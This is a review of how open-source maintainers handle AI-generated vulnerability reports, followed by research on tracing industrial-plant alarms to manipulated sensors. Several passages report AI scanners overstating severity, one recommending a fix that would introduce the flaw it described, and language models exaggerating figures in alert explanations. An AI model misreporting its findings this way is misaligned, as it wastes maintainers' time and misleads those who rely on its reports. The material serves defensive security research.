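Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but only five of those problems were vulnerabilities. The scanner had given nearly all the reports its lowest rating, and even that was usually too high. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". The curl project had recently raised its threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities, so some of the other 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities earlier in the year.

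The report that was completely wrong recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability it described. One such case in 45 is rare, but it means maintainers have to check a proposed fix as carefully as the finding.

Some of the scanner's patches were almost exactly right. More often, a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote his post. He said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

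The slides also quote an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At an assumed 30 minutes each, which is short by curl's standards, reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

### How curl tries to cope

Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to submit low- and medium-severity reports as public GitHub issues, where anyone can comment. Only high and critical reports stay private. In the last few years, the maintainers could quickly place more than 90% of submissions below high severity, so the change affects nearly all reports. Stenberg admits that a public report takes just as much work, but he hopes more people will share it. He also accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit a minor flaw before users get the fix.

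curl cannot simply dismiss low-severity vulnerabilities. Under the rules of the CVE programme, a reporter can appeal, and someone else may then issue the entry. What the maintainers can do is set the bar higher, and they are not alone in this. Neil (2026), who maintains another open-source project, says that all its recent vulnerability reports were obviously AI-generated. The project has become far more selective about severity and sometimes declines to issue a CVE for a minor flaw.

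### The GitHub and Microsoft pilot

GitHub and its owner Microsoft tried moving the assessment to somebody other than the maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, announced on 17 November that their pilot had turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 private reports for six open-source projects. 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the steps:

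1. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the projects' code.
2. GitHub Security Lab, a team of security researchers, removed duplicates.
3. Seven researchers from Microsoft's FORGE Lab checked by hand that each problem was real and worked out a specific fix.
4. Only then did the maintainers receive a private report.

The scanning system is codenamed MDASH. According to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026), the team behind it includes several people from Team Atlanta, which won the DARPA contest with ATLANTIS.

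If "thousands" means at least 2,000, at most one raw finding in twenty reached a maintainer. That is not the model's error rate, because many of the discarded findings were duplicates. Manual checking took about two days per project. Projects averaged 16 or 17 reports each, so a report took roughly an hour of work if one researcher did the checking, and most of a working day if all seven did.

By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had appeared in a release. Anthropic's count of patched findings includes only released fixes, so the fairer comparison is with those 14. They make up 14% of the flaws, barely more than Anthropic's one in eight. The pilot's reports may have been too recent for more of the fixes to have been released.

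The maintainers' comments were favourable. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-editing program, said that it used to take 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report before starting on a fix. According to 商傳媒, the checked reports made this much more efficient. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library, said that the bottleneck was now fixing vulnerabilities rather than finding them, and that fixes depend on maintainers' limited time.

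This only seems to contradict Stenberg, who says that the fix is usually quick once the maintainers have confirmed a vulnerability. Researchers had already assessed the reports that Netty's maintainers received, so the maintainers mostly had to make repairs. curl's maintainers have to assess the reports as well as fix the vulnerabilities.

The pilot had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the maintainers benefited more from the manual check or from the proposed fix. All six projects also came from a list that GitHub already funds, and they may have more capacity than most. But the approach has also worked on Linux, where FORGE Lab used the same system and its 59 reports led to 38 accepted fixes and 33 CVEs, according to *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026). GitHub Security Lab similarly requires a researcher to check every report from its own AI audits, according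 to *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (Zorz, 2026).

### Google's changes to its bounties

Google first tried to keep its open-source bounty running by asking for better evidence. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) quotes its March announcement that Google would "now require higher-quality proof" for some rewards so that its reviewers could concentrate on the most critical threats. Acceptable proof included a merged patch or a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for automatically testing open-source programs with unusual inputs. The quoted passage only raises the standard of proof, which an AI-written report could still meet, although CSO Online presented the change as a ban on AI-generated submissions.

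Reports kept arriving despite the stricter rules. By early October Google had stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the programme. Keverenge (2026) says in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google acted after a sharp rise in automated submissions. Garland (2026) reports in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* that Google considers the vast majority of these submissions invalid. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 and still runs its Patch Rewards programme. Another scheme, the Internet Bug Bounty, has also paused new submissions. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* notes that 80% of the scheme's payouts had rewarded discoveries and 20% had supported repairs.

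Invented reports to curl had nearly vanished by spring, but Google's experience in October was very different. Money may explain some of the difference, because Google paid up to $31,337 for a report and curl had stopped paying. A large prize makes it worthwhile to submit many weak reports in the hope that one succeeds. The two projects may also classify reports differently. Google's complaints in March covered bugs with little security impact as well as invented ones, and curl would file many of the low-impact bugs under "just a bug". Better models probably helped curl too, since accurate AI findings were already arriving in December, before the bounty ended.

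### Are vulnerability reports still special?

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that maintainers should stop giving vulnerability reports special treatment. He writes that open-source maintainers customarily owe nothing to people who report ordinary problems. Vulnerability reports were an exception because the reporter supplied a rare insight and kept it secret until the maintainers had a fix. In return, the maintainers replied promptly and gave the reporter credit.

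Valsorda argues that both services have lost much of their value because language models are now as good as almost any security researcher, and maintainers and attackers can run them too. The scarce resource is the work of deciding which findings are real. A maintainer has no reason to trust a stranger's verdict, so outside reports are about as useful as a model's raw output. Secrecy also protects users less, as Anthropic later argued when it shortened its disclosure window, although attackers also have to sort through their models' findings. He recommends that maintainers concentrate on assessment, fast repairs and prevention, and run the models automatically on their own code.

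Stenberg partly agrees in his post on OSS Scanner, since he expected that others would soon have found and reported the same flaws anyway. The pilot also fits the argument, because it relied on researchers the maintainers had reason to trust.

But outsiders still send curl real vulnerabilities even though it already uses AI code analysers and AI reviewers, so their reports contain insight that the maintainers lack. Valsorda could reply that the maintainers would find these flaws themselves if they put the time they spend reading reports into better scans, though nobody appears to have tested that.

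Stenberg has also replied to people who tell him to ignore all AI-written reports. He says ignoring them would leave users exposed to real vulnerabilities, damage curl's reputation and let down customers who pay for support.

In July 2026, curl took a month-long break from accepting vulnerability reports, which is the closest thing to a test of ignoring them. Valsorda first thought that this went too far, then found he had no argument against it. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* and the posts around it that the maintainers recovered, no emergency occurred and no worried company bought a support contract. He could not yet say whether attackers had gained anything. Gascón (2026) describes in *Newsletter #017* a similar break, from 17 September to 6 October, by the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects. The foundation watched for emergencies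 and saw none.

A quiet month proves little, because serious flaws in curl are rare. Before October 2026 the project had published only two high-severity vulnerabilities since 2021. Then a report revealed a third, and the maintainers brought the next release forward to 14 October to fix it, keeping the details secret until that day. Both the report's insight and the secrecy mattered here, and a project that had stopped reading reports might have missed the flaw.

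InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Like Valsorda, he concludes that projects have to patch faster. His argument also implies that curl's public reports are riskier, because a detailed report is such a clue. Keeping only the serious reports private is a reasonable compromise as long as the maintainers can recognise them early. Stenberg thinks they can, because researchers almost never understate the severity of their findings.

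### What maintainers ask for

First of all, maintainers want a way to reproduce the problem, and AI has helped most with this. Stenberg says that building a reproducer used to be a complicated part of a researcher's work and now takes "a prompt or two". Google relies on reproducers the most. Under its new guidance for Chrome and Android, quoted in Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, the best reports are concise and contain "only a reproducer and the necessary artifacts". Such reports are quicker to read, but they omit most of the explanation, so Google has to work out the impact itself.

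Few companies are as well placed to do that as Google. For smaller projects, the most useful explanation would be a short account of who could attack whom in a realistic use of the program. The 45 reports from OSS Scanner show that a report with a reproducer can still lack a lot if it gets this wrong. Stenberg suggests that submitters begin reports with a paragraph of their own that briefly explains the problem. AI-written reports now run to hundreds of lines and often repeat themselves.

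In *I want your own words* (2026), a developer who writes as seanmonstar asks for the same thing, complaining that language models write far too much and that he cannot tell whether the sender understood the report well enough to answer questions. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that many reporters lack the knowledge to help with follow-up questions (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). He estimated that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, while some now get hundreds at once.

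Maintainers also want a fix. Stenberg says in his slides that AI-written reports rarely contain one, although OSS Scanner and the pilot both supplied fixes. A patch is most useful when someone has tested it, as the organisers of the DARPA contest did, and testing would have caught the backwards advice that curl received.

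## Tracing alarms to manipulated sensors in water treatment and chemical plants

Unlike a software maintainer, who can rerun a program to see whether a reported flaw crashes it, a plant operator cannot rerun an attack on a water tank to check an alarm. When an anomaly detector raises an alarm, the operator must decide which of dozens or hundreds of sensors and actuators to inspect first. Several research groups have used attribution to rank these components by how much each contributed to the alarm. These rankings are easier to test than attributions for fraud scores, because researchers can stage an attack and check whether the component they tampered with ranks first.

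### How a detector raises an alarm

Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, tested these rankings on 156 manipulations, far more than earlier studies. Their main detectors are neural networks that read the values of every component over the past 50 time steps and predict the next value of each. The networks train only on normal operation, so they predict what the plant would do if nothing were wrong. Software then squares the difference between each actual value *x*<sub>j</sub> and its prediction and averages the results over all *n* components:

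$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2$$

If *E* exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. Fung and colleagues set the threshold so that 99.95% of the errors in normal operation stayed below it. With one reading per second, *E* would still exceed the threshold for about 43 seconds a day in normal operation.

Suppose an intruder makes a tank's level sensor read slightly too low. The controller opens the inlet valve in response, and more water flows in. The values in this invented example are standard deviations from each component's average.

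| Component | Predicted | Actual | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level sensor (falsified) | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Inlet valve | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Inflow meter | 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.25 |
| Outlet pump | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The errors add up to 3.51, an average of 0.88, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the detector raises an alarm. Because the average covers the whole plant, it doesn't show which sensor was falsified. The separate errors don't reliably show this either, since the largest belongs to the inflow meter, which is working correctly, and the falsified sensor has only the third largest.

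An alarm of this kind also doesn't identify the type of attack. A detector trained on labelled attacks can name the types it recognises, but it may recognise little else. Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022), in *A False Sense of Security?*, tested three such detectors on network traffic from a gas pipeline system built for security research. They removed one category of attack at a time from the training data and checked whether the detectors still caught it. For one category, a neural network's detection rate fell from 90.3% to 6.3% when that category was removed. For another, two of the three detectors still caught nearly everything. The detectors that Fung and colleagues used never train on attacks, so they avoid this weakness but can't name the type of attack.

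Some plants instead use rules, such as one requiring the inlet valve to be closed when the tank is full. A broken rule points to the components involved, as a readable model would. Writing good rules takes detailed knowledge of the process and a lot of engineering work, so researchers turned to models that learn from data.

### Two water plants and a simulated chemical plant

SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a scaled-down, six-stage treatment plant in Singapore with 51 sensors and actuators. WADI (Water Distribution) is a connected distribution network with more than 120 sensors and actuators. Their operators recorded days of normal operation, then attacked their own equipment by replacing sensor readings or actuator commands, and logged what they had changed and when.

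The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant based on a real process that its publishers anonymised. Fung and colleagues adapted the simulator to change one component per run by two, three or five standard deviations.

| Plant | Sensors manipulated | Actuators manipulated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 24 | 19 | 43 |
| WADI | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Tennessee Eastman | 56 | 33 | 89 |

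The table counts manipulations, so a component can appear more than once, and an attack on two components counts twice. More than half of the manipulations come from the simulator, where they are unusual events rather than attacks with a goal.

Fung and colleagues compared five detectors. Three were neural networks: a convolutional network (CNN), which detects short patterns over time, and two recurrent networks (GRU and LSTM), which carry information forward from earlier readings. The other two, AR and PASAD, are statistical methods that treat each component separately. AR predicts a component's next value from its past values, and PASAD measures how far the component's signal has moved from its usual pattern.

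The simplest ranking sorts the components by their prediction errors. Fung and colleagues compared this ranking with eight attribution methods, including SHAP, LIME and several gradient methods. LEMNA, the variant of LIME for security applications, fits a mixture of regressions rather than one weighted sum. It also favours similar weights for neighbouring inputs, which suits ordered data such as readings over time.

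To choose among the eight methods, Fung and colleagues changed one input by two standard deviations, in a setup where that change was the only source of error. With the CNN on SWaT, ranking by raw error put the changed component 16th on average. SHAP and the saliency map (each reading multiplied by the gradient of the total error) put it between second and third, and LEMNA about fourth. Integrated gradients, which Warnecke and colleagues had rated among the best methods for security, did worse than the plain saliency map. Fung and colleagues suspect this is because no single baseline can represent a plant with many normal states.

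### How often the largest error marks the right component

To compare methods across plants of different sizes, Fung and colleagues devised AvgRank. It divides the manipulated component's place in the ranking, *r*, by the number of components in the plant, *n*, and averages the result over all *m* manipulations:

$$\text{AvgRank} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{r_i}{n_i}$$

If the manipulated component ranks 10th of 50, the score is 0.2. Lower scores are better, and a random order would average about 0.5. An average of 0.2 can also come from widely spread ranks, such as one component in first place and another in 19th, both out of 50.

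The next table shows how well raw prediction errors at the time of the alarm identified the manipulated component.

| Detector | Manipulations detected | Ranked first | In the top 5 | In the top 10 | AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |

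Even with the CNN, the largest error led to the manipulated component in only 39% of detected cases, and in 26% of all cases when the 53 manipulations that the CNN missed are included.

The two statistical detectors caught the most manipulations but were the worst at ranking the components. Fung and colleagues attribute the poor rankings to the detectors treating each component separately. When a valve reacts normally to a false sensor reading, such a detector cannot take the connection into account, so the valve looks as abnormal as the sensor.

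Earlier studies had reported better results. Kravchik and Shabtai used a CNN on SWaT and reported that the components with the largest errors included the right one in eight of ten attacks. Hwang and Lee found the right component among the top three in both attacks they examined. These samples are weak evidence because Fung and colleagues count 32 attacks in SWaT, so even ten is a minority, and two is very few.

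The drop from 80% to 39% overstates the disagreement, though, because Kravchik and Shabtai considered up to four components per attack. The top-five results are a closer comparison, and there the neural networks reached 55% to 63%. That is still clearly below 80%, and an operator who checked five components would often miss the cause.

### Alarms that come too late or too early

The attribution methods that had done so well on the artificial benchmark did worse than raw errors on actual manipulations, largely because of timing. With the CNN, for example, AvgRank (lower is better) at the time of the alarm was 0.224 for SHAP and 0.246 for LEMNA, against 0.187 for raw errors.

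In attack 10 on SWaT, the attacker set the reading of a chemical sensor, AIT504, to 16, which shut down the reverse-osmosis stage. The sensor's own prediction error was too small to trigger an alarm. The GRU network raised an alarm more than 100 seconds later, once other components had moved away from their expected values and raised the total error. By then, the 50 readings the detector was using contained many side effects of the attack. An attribution computed from them explains the alarm, but the original false reading is hard to pick out because many components now look abnormal.

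An alarm can also come too early for attribution. If the detector reacts within 50 time steps, its input still includes readings from before the attack. This happened in 52 of the CNN's 103 detections. The table gives the CNN's AvgRank by detection delay.

| Time steps from start to alarm | Detections | Raw errors | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 52 | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.388 |
| 50 to 99 | 10 | 0.228 | 0.113 | 0.122 |
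| 100 or more | 41 | 0.095 | 0.182 | 0.096 |

LEMNA did worst on early alarms, where its ranking was not much better than a random order. Both LEMNA and raw errors did well on late alarms. Attack 10 shows how side effects can hide a cause, but early alarms worsened the averages more. Each row covers different attacks, so some of the contrast may come from the attacks themselves. The finding is still awkward for plants because operators want fast alarms.

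Fung and colleagues also tested ideal timing, in which the 50 readings begin when the attack does. This more than halved LEMNA's AvgRank.

| Detector | LEMNA, at the alarm | LEMNA, ideal timing | Raw errors, at the alarm | Raw errors, ideal timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.246 | 0.112 | 0.187 | 0.164 |
| GRU | 0.242 | 0.083 | 0.141 | 0.146 |
| LSTM | 0.236 | 0.107 | 0.171 | 0.177 |

In a plant the size of SWaT, this would move the manipulated component from about 12th place to between fourth and sixth. LEMNA was then the best single method with all three networks, while the raw errors hardly changed.

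Control room operators do not know when an attack started, so they cannot achieve the ideal figures during an incident. The figures are more relevant afterwards, because many plants store their readings and an engineer can go back over them and try several starting points. LEMNA worked about as well on manipulations that the CNN had missed (0.106) as on those it had caught (0.112), whereas raw errors did much worse on the missed ones (0.334 against 0.164). An investigator could therefore use LEMNA on an attack that never set off an alarm, if someone noticed it in another way.

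### On/off actuators and combined rankings

The type of component matters about as much as the timing. The figures below are again AvgRank for the CNN, with ideal timing.

| Manipulated component | Raw errors | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0.162 | 0.085 |
| Actuator with a continuous setting | 0.306 | 0.034 |
| On/off actuator | 0.330 | 0.291 |

LEMNA nearly always found a manipulated actuator with a continuous setting but did badly on pumps and valves that are either on or off. SHAP and the saliency map also did badly on these. Fung and colleagues think this is because the methods treat an on/off setting as if it could take values in between, as if a pump could be 0.4 on.

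The continuous actuators probably belong mostly to the simulated chemical plant, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the plants. The weakness is still serious for water plants, because 27 of the 67 manipulations in SWaT and WADI targeted actuators. All the methods also ranked large changes higher than small ones. This limits their value, because operators need the least help with a component that is obviously out of range.

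Because the methods fail in different places, Fung and colleagues combined three of them. They put the scores on a common scale and added them up, with extra weight β for the attribution methods when the component is an actuator:

$$s = \begin{cases} s_{\text{error}} + s_{\text{saliency}} + s_{\text{LEMNA}} & \text{for a sensor}\\ s_{\text{error}} + \beta\,(s_{\text{saliency}} + s_{\text{LEMNA}}) & \text{for an actuator}\end{cases}$$

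Suppose a valve scores 0.2 on error, 0.5 on the saliency map and 0.6 on LEMNA. With β = 2.5, its total is 0.2 + 2.5 × (0.5 + 0.6) = 2.95. A sensor with the same three scores has a total of 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.3.

The combination beat each individual method at most points in time, whether Fung and colleagues measured time from the start of the attack or from the alarm. The best practical version used β = 2.5 and readings from 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. The researchers seem to have chosen these settings on the same manipulations they used for testing, so the gain might be smaller at a new plant. But an average with no extra weight for actuators also beat the individual methods, so the improvement does not depend entirely on tuning.

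All of these figures are for real manipulations. Fung and colleagues did not examine the rankings for false alarms, although an operator first has to decide whether an alarm is real. A ranking always puts some component first, even when nothing in the plant is wrong.

### What seven practitioners thought of imperfect lists

Fung and colleagues surveyed seven people who work with industrial control systems to find out whether an unreliable list would still be useful. Most were security engineers, consultants or managers, although the paper calls them operators. Only one had a job title that mentioned any kind of operating work, and that person supervised the ground control of unmanned vehicles. All seven had used rule-based detectors, and four had also used machine-learning detectors.

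The participants saw a sample list for an attack on SWaT, from an earlier version of the study with 34 components. They rated how useful lists with different numbers of components and different error rates would be, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The error rate is how often a list would leave out the manipulated component. The table gives the average rating, with the error rate in brackets.

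| Components shown | High error rate | Medium error rate | Low error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |
| All 34 | – | – | 2.43 (0%) |

The high error rates roughly match those of raw errors on SWaT with the LSTM at the time of the alarm, and the medium rates match those of the combined method. Fung and colleagues conclude that practitioners would find their best method moderately useful. The ratings support this only for a list of 20, which is more than half the plant. With shorter lists, the same method received ratings between 2.00 and 2.86.

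They also conclude that practitioners prefer lists of 10 to 20 components, but this is less certain because the longer lists in each column of the table usually had lower error rates too. Where the error rates are equal, the shorter list often scored higher. At a 10% error rate, a list of five scored 4.14 and a list of 20 scored 3.14. At 20%, lists of two and ten scored the same. Participants may also have judged each rate against the other two in the same question, where 10% was the lowest rate for five components but the middle one for 20. With seven participants, the survey cannot separate these effects.

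In written answers, one participant wanted a list of at most ten components with very few misses, and noted that the right length depends on how much work each component takes to test. Another preferred less information because false leads take effort to investigate, while two generally wanted more. Several said they would use a list to choose which tests to run or which written procedure to follow, or would combine it with the control system's logs. Three complained that false alarms already led to what Fung and colleagues call "wild goose chases".

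The survey asked for opinions about hypothetical lists. A favourable opinion does not show that the lists would help anyone find a manipulated component faster. The payment analysts' opinions have the same limitation: they do not show better performance at work.

### Interactions, time windows and counterfactuals

Researchers have since tried to fix the weaknesses that the 2024 study exposed. One is that most methods score each component by itself, although a plant's sensors and actuators constantly affect one another. Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, made altered copies of the readings at the time of an alarm, as LIME does, but fitted a model that also has a term for every pair of components:

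$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \langle v_i, v_j\rangle\, x_i x_j$$

The weight *w*<sub>i</sub> is a component's own contribution. Each component also has a short list of numbers, *v*<sub>i</sub>. Multiplying the lists of two components together gives the weight of that pair, so the model does not have to learn a separate weight for every pair. In one SWaT attack on two chemical sensors, AIT402 and AIT502, the model gave both sensors high individual weights and found a strong link between them.

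The pair terms helped on SWaT attacks that changed several components, where AvgRank was 0.154, compared with 0.189 for SHAP and 0.201 for LEMNA. But the detector caught only eight such attacks. Over all SWaT attacks, the new method did worse than SHAP (0.341 against 0.291). Avdalović and colleagues did not compare it with raw prediction errors, which had outperformed both SHAP and LEMNA at the time of the alarm in the 2024 study.

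Ordinary SHAP treats every value in a time window as a separate feature, so a window of 50 readings from each of 51 components has 2,550 features. *ShaTS* (2025) groups the readings before computing Shapley values, so that an operator can see which moment, component or stage of the process contributed most to an alarm. On SWaT, it located anomalies better than SHAP and needed less computation.

Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, changed what the method compares an alarm with. Filling in a sensor's average reading can create a state that the plant could never be in, such as a high flow through a closed valve, and the detector's response to an impossible state explains little. They instead search the records for normal periods that resemble the present one, and replace one sensor's readings at a time with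 those from the similar periods:

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(f(W) - f(W_{j \leftarrow k})\bigr)$$

Here *f* is the anomaly score, *W* is the window of readings, and *W*<sub>j←k</sub> is the same window with sensor *j*'s readings replaced by those from the *k*-th similar period. Mishra and colleagues used three periods. If the score is 10 and the three replacements lower it to 4, 5 and 3, the sensor's share is the average fall, 6. Sipple and Youssef similarly compared faulty machines with the nearest example of normal operation.

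The next table shows the average share of manipulated components that each method ranked in its top three or top ten on SWaT. The last row shows the share expected from picking components at random.

| Method | Top 3 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues, better version | 0.537 | 0.694 |
| ShaTS | 0.393 | 0.601 |
| KernelSHAP (a general form of SHAP) | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| Random choice | 0.059 | 0.196 |

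This is a real advance over ShaTS, and it held with all five types of detector that Mishra and colleagues tried. The comparison with SHAP is less convincing, because they may have applied SHAP in a way that put it at a disadvantage. Their KernelSHAP did worse than chance, whereas SHAP did clearly better than chance in the 2024 study. Even the best method left almost a third of the manipulated components out of its top ten.

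*Counterfactual Explanation for Anomaly Detection using Graph Neural Network* (Shi, Srinivasan and Pashami, 2025) looks for the smallest change in the readings that would make an alarm disappear. Its software picks the two components with the largest errors and one that the detector has linked to them, then adjusts only those three. This cancelled the alarm in 97% of cases on SWaT and 57% on WADI. Without the selection step, the software altered 77% of SWaT's components and succeeded less often.

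In one SWaT attack, the attacker set the reading of flow meter FIT-401 to zero, which caused pump P-501 to switch off. The counterfactual raised both values. An operator would learn that the two components are linked, but not which one the attacker had manipulated. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the adjusted components included the manipulated one. Since the search starts with the largest errors, it probably has the same weakness as ranking by raw error.

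Another approach learns which components drive which others and traces an anomaly back to its source. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security in Water Systems* (Homaei, Tarif and colleagues, 2025) reports that its system ranked the right component first in 78.4% of cases, compared with 45.2% for SHAP. That figure calls for some caution. In the paper's main example, the first SWaT attack, the system identified a tank's level sensor, LIT101, which the paper says the attacker manipulated. *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the same attack and cites the log as showing that the attacker forced open the inlet valve, MV101, and the tank overflowed. If so, the level reading was a symptom, and the first paper counted a wrong answer as correct.

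### Explanations written by language models

A ranking leaves the operator to work out what a high score for MV101 means. Woo and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5-mini, to turn the detector's findings into sentences. Their system works in four steps:

1. The detector learns how each sensor normally behaves for each combination of actuator settings, such as a tank level that rises steadily while the inlet valve is open.
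2. The language model writes a sentence or two about what to expect from each related pair of sensor and actuator.
3. During operation, the detector checks whether the current readings fall within the normal range for the current settings.
4. The language model receives the detector's result, the actuator settings and the expected behaviour. It then describes the mismatch and names the actuators that fit worst.

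For the attack on the inlet valve, MV101, the model described the tank level as abnormal, rising and unstable, and suggested checking MV101 and a pump, P101. Even if an explanation like this does not reflect exactly how the detector reached its result, it is more useful to the operator than a score because someone can check whether the valve is open.

It is a single worked example, however, and Woo and colleagues did not measure how often the explanations are right. The language models that OCBC tested for explaining alerts about money mules sometimes exaggerated the numbers they received, and the same could happen here. The detector alone usually decides whether to raise an alarm. When the current settings match nothing the detector has learned, the language model makes that decision too, so its explanation no longer rests on an independent result.

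*Detect First, Explain Later* (2026) also leaves detection to a separate system and uses a language model only for interpretation. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026) uses locally run language models to distinguish problems in the process, the instrument and the data path, which operators need to tell apart.

*Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (Kong and Youssef, 2026) uses the language model itself as the detector. The model classifies traffic in Modbus, a common protocol for industrial equipment, as normal or critical, and cites the parts of the message that support its answer. Kong and Youssef tested whether the cited parts were enough to produce the same answer and whether the answer depended on them, and found that they often did matter to the model's decision. This is evidence of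 faithfulness, which few of the other studies tested, but it does not show that the decision was right. They present the citations as signals for an audit rather than full explanations for people.

Avdalović, Shi, Woo and their colleagues did not test their explanations with operators. Mishra and colleagues came closest, in a case study with Paul Wurth, a company that builds blast furnaces. They compared their method's results with past anomalies that experts had annotated in data from a working furnace with more than 100 sensors, and the experts found that the causes it identified agreed well with known failures. However, they did not count how many were right, and no operator used the method to deal with an alarm. Evidence from practitioners therefore still comes mainly from the seven-person survey and later interviews with 18 practitioners.

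## What operators of industrial plants say they need from AI alarms

The seven-person survey asked how useful a list of suspect components would be, which assumes that such a list is what people in plants lack. In *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) asked more broadly why few plants use AI-based detectors, even though these can catch attacks. They interviewed 18 practitioners who protect industrial control systems about how they handle alarms and what they think of AI.

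Two other research groups asked similar people. *Frontline responders* (Asiri, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2025), a study from Cardiff and Purdue universities, used two written surveys about the signs that reveal an intrusion. For *Exploiting user-centred design to secure industrial control systems* (2024), Nunes, Kayan and colleagues asked three experts what a security system should show, sketched the screens and then asked the experts to criticise the sketches.

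### Few of the people asked run a plant

*Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024), a poster on the interviews, lists engineers, vendors and consultants among the participants. About a quarter of the 32 people in the first Cardiff and Purdue survey were academics. All 20 in the second had security jobs, such as incident response lead or threat hunter. The three design experts, who each worked for an organisation that specialises in control-system security, advised the researchers to consult more people who routinely operate a plant.

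Much of what these studies report about control room staff is therefore second-hand. A security consultant may know that operators ignore certain alarms but know less about what would make operators stop ignoring them.

Part of the reason is that plant experts are hard to recruit for studies. Asiri and colleagues first planned interviews and focus groups, but all ten experts they approached declined, citing company privacy rules, the risk of revealing weaknesses or past attacks, and data protection law. Anonymous surveys worked better, though 44 of the 76 people invited to the first one said no. Those who do take part may come from unusually open companies.

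### Why diagnosis is harder than detection

Fung and colleagues divide the work on alarms into three phases:

1. Before an incident, staff set up the system that raises alarms.
2. During an incident, they diagnose the alarm and coordinate the response.
3. Afterwards, they analyse the data to improve the alarm rules.

Research on AI for industrial plants has concentrated on the first phase, detection. Fung and colleagues found that practitioners often struggle with later tasks, such as diagnosis, and propose building AI tools for those too. A better detector alone would help little with those later tasks, and might add to the work if it raised more alarms to diagnose.

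The SANS *State of ICS/OT Security 2025 Report*, an industry survey, found that organisations now detect and contain intrusions faster than ever but are still slow to restore full operation. Slow diagnosis is one possible cause, but a plant may also have to wait for spare parts or safety checks.

Diagnosis is hard partly because different causes look alike. The University of Glasgow's *Data Driven Anomaly Detection and Explainability* says this of attacks on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and motors, and adds that investigators have no commercial forensic tools for control systems. The first survey by Asiri and colleagues let its 32 participants choose more than one security gap. Thirty chose the difficulty of telling malicious activity from legitimate activity, 27 chose a lack of thorough knowledge of how the systems work, and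 24 chose not knowing where to find the crucial evidence.

Suppose a detector raises an alarm because a pump is running faster than usual. An engineer or an intruder may have increased its speed setting. An attribution method that ranks the pump first has found the right component in both cases, but somebody still has to check the maintenance log or phone the engineer to find out which it was.

The person who receives an alarm may not know whom to phone about it. Many companies send alarms to a security operations centre, a team that watches for attacks, often around the clock. Gnanasekaran and colleagues note that a centre covering both office computers and plant equipment can monitor activity across the two, but may dilute the expertise that control systems require. Participants in the Cardiff and Purdue study said that office-trained analysts can mistake a change to a pump's setting or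 a PLC's timer for a routine adjustment. They said plant engineers would notice the change, but might see nothing odd in an operator's screen opening a connection to an unknown outside computer.

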